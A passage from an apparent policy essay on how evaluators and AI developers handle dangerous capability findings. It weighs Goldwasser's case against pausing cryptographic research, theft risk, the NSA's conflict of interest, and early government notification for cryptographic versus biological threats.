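*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) accepts the case for coordination but not for a pause. Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at MIT who won the Turing Award, welcomed closer work between AI companies, security agencies and researchers, especially when people need time to assess a discovery and protect themselves. But she distinguished caution about disclosing a discovery from slowing discovery itself. Cryptography is trustworthy because people have spent decades trying to break it in the open, and nobody can assume that a mathematical result will stay within one country or a few companies. The article discloses that Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

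The reported figures partly support her argument. One of Reuters' sources said the pause delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and mentioned estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right, the pause used up about two-thirds of the time in which American companies could find weaknesses first. But both are rough, and a lead in general ability may not be the same as a lead in cryptography.

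The best argument for a pause is the risk of theft. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work. If it did, further research might arm an adversary before defenders were ready. That risk could justify stopping for a few weeks to secure the results, but it is a weaker reason for an open-ended halt, because an adversary with capable models could repeat the work without stealing anything.

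The NSA also has a conflict of interest. It protects American networks and breaks other people's codes, so a weakness that threatens the public may be useful to it. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about these weaknesses, and argues that the government's process for deciding whether to reveal a flaw favours secrecy. Nothing public shows that the NSA wanted to exploit them, and its advice to replace the affected encryption suggests it did not. But an evaluator who gives a finding to one agency may lose any say in what happens next. According to one of Reuters' sources, some foreign cryptographers risked losing access to their own work if the government classified it.

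Evaluators can avoid some of these problems while keeping the advantages of early notice. They should tell an agency whose job is defence, such as CISA for a hacking technique, and preferably more than one. They should give the date by which they expect to warn the public and ask for written reasons if the agency wants longer, but not offer to stop checking the finding. A small nonprofit has far less power than OpenAI to refuse a government, so it would help to agree on these terms with the developer and the agency before there is anything to report.

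The case for telling a government early is stronger for biology than for cryptography. The United States has renounced biological weapons, so its health and security agencies have less reason to keep such a danger secret. Preparing a defence may also require vaccines or controls on laboratory supplies, which no AI company can provide. If a specialist confirmed the danger in the biology pages, officials who can prepare those defences should hear about it at about the same time as the developer gets the specialist's opinion. They should be told even if the developer agrees to delay the launch, because other models may soon have the same ability.
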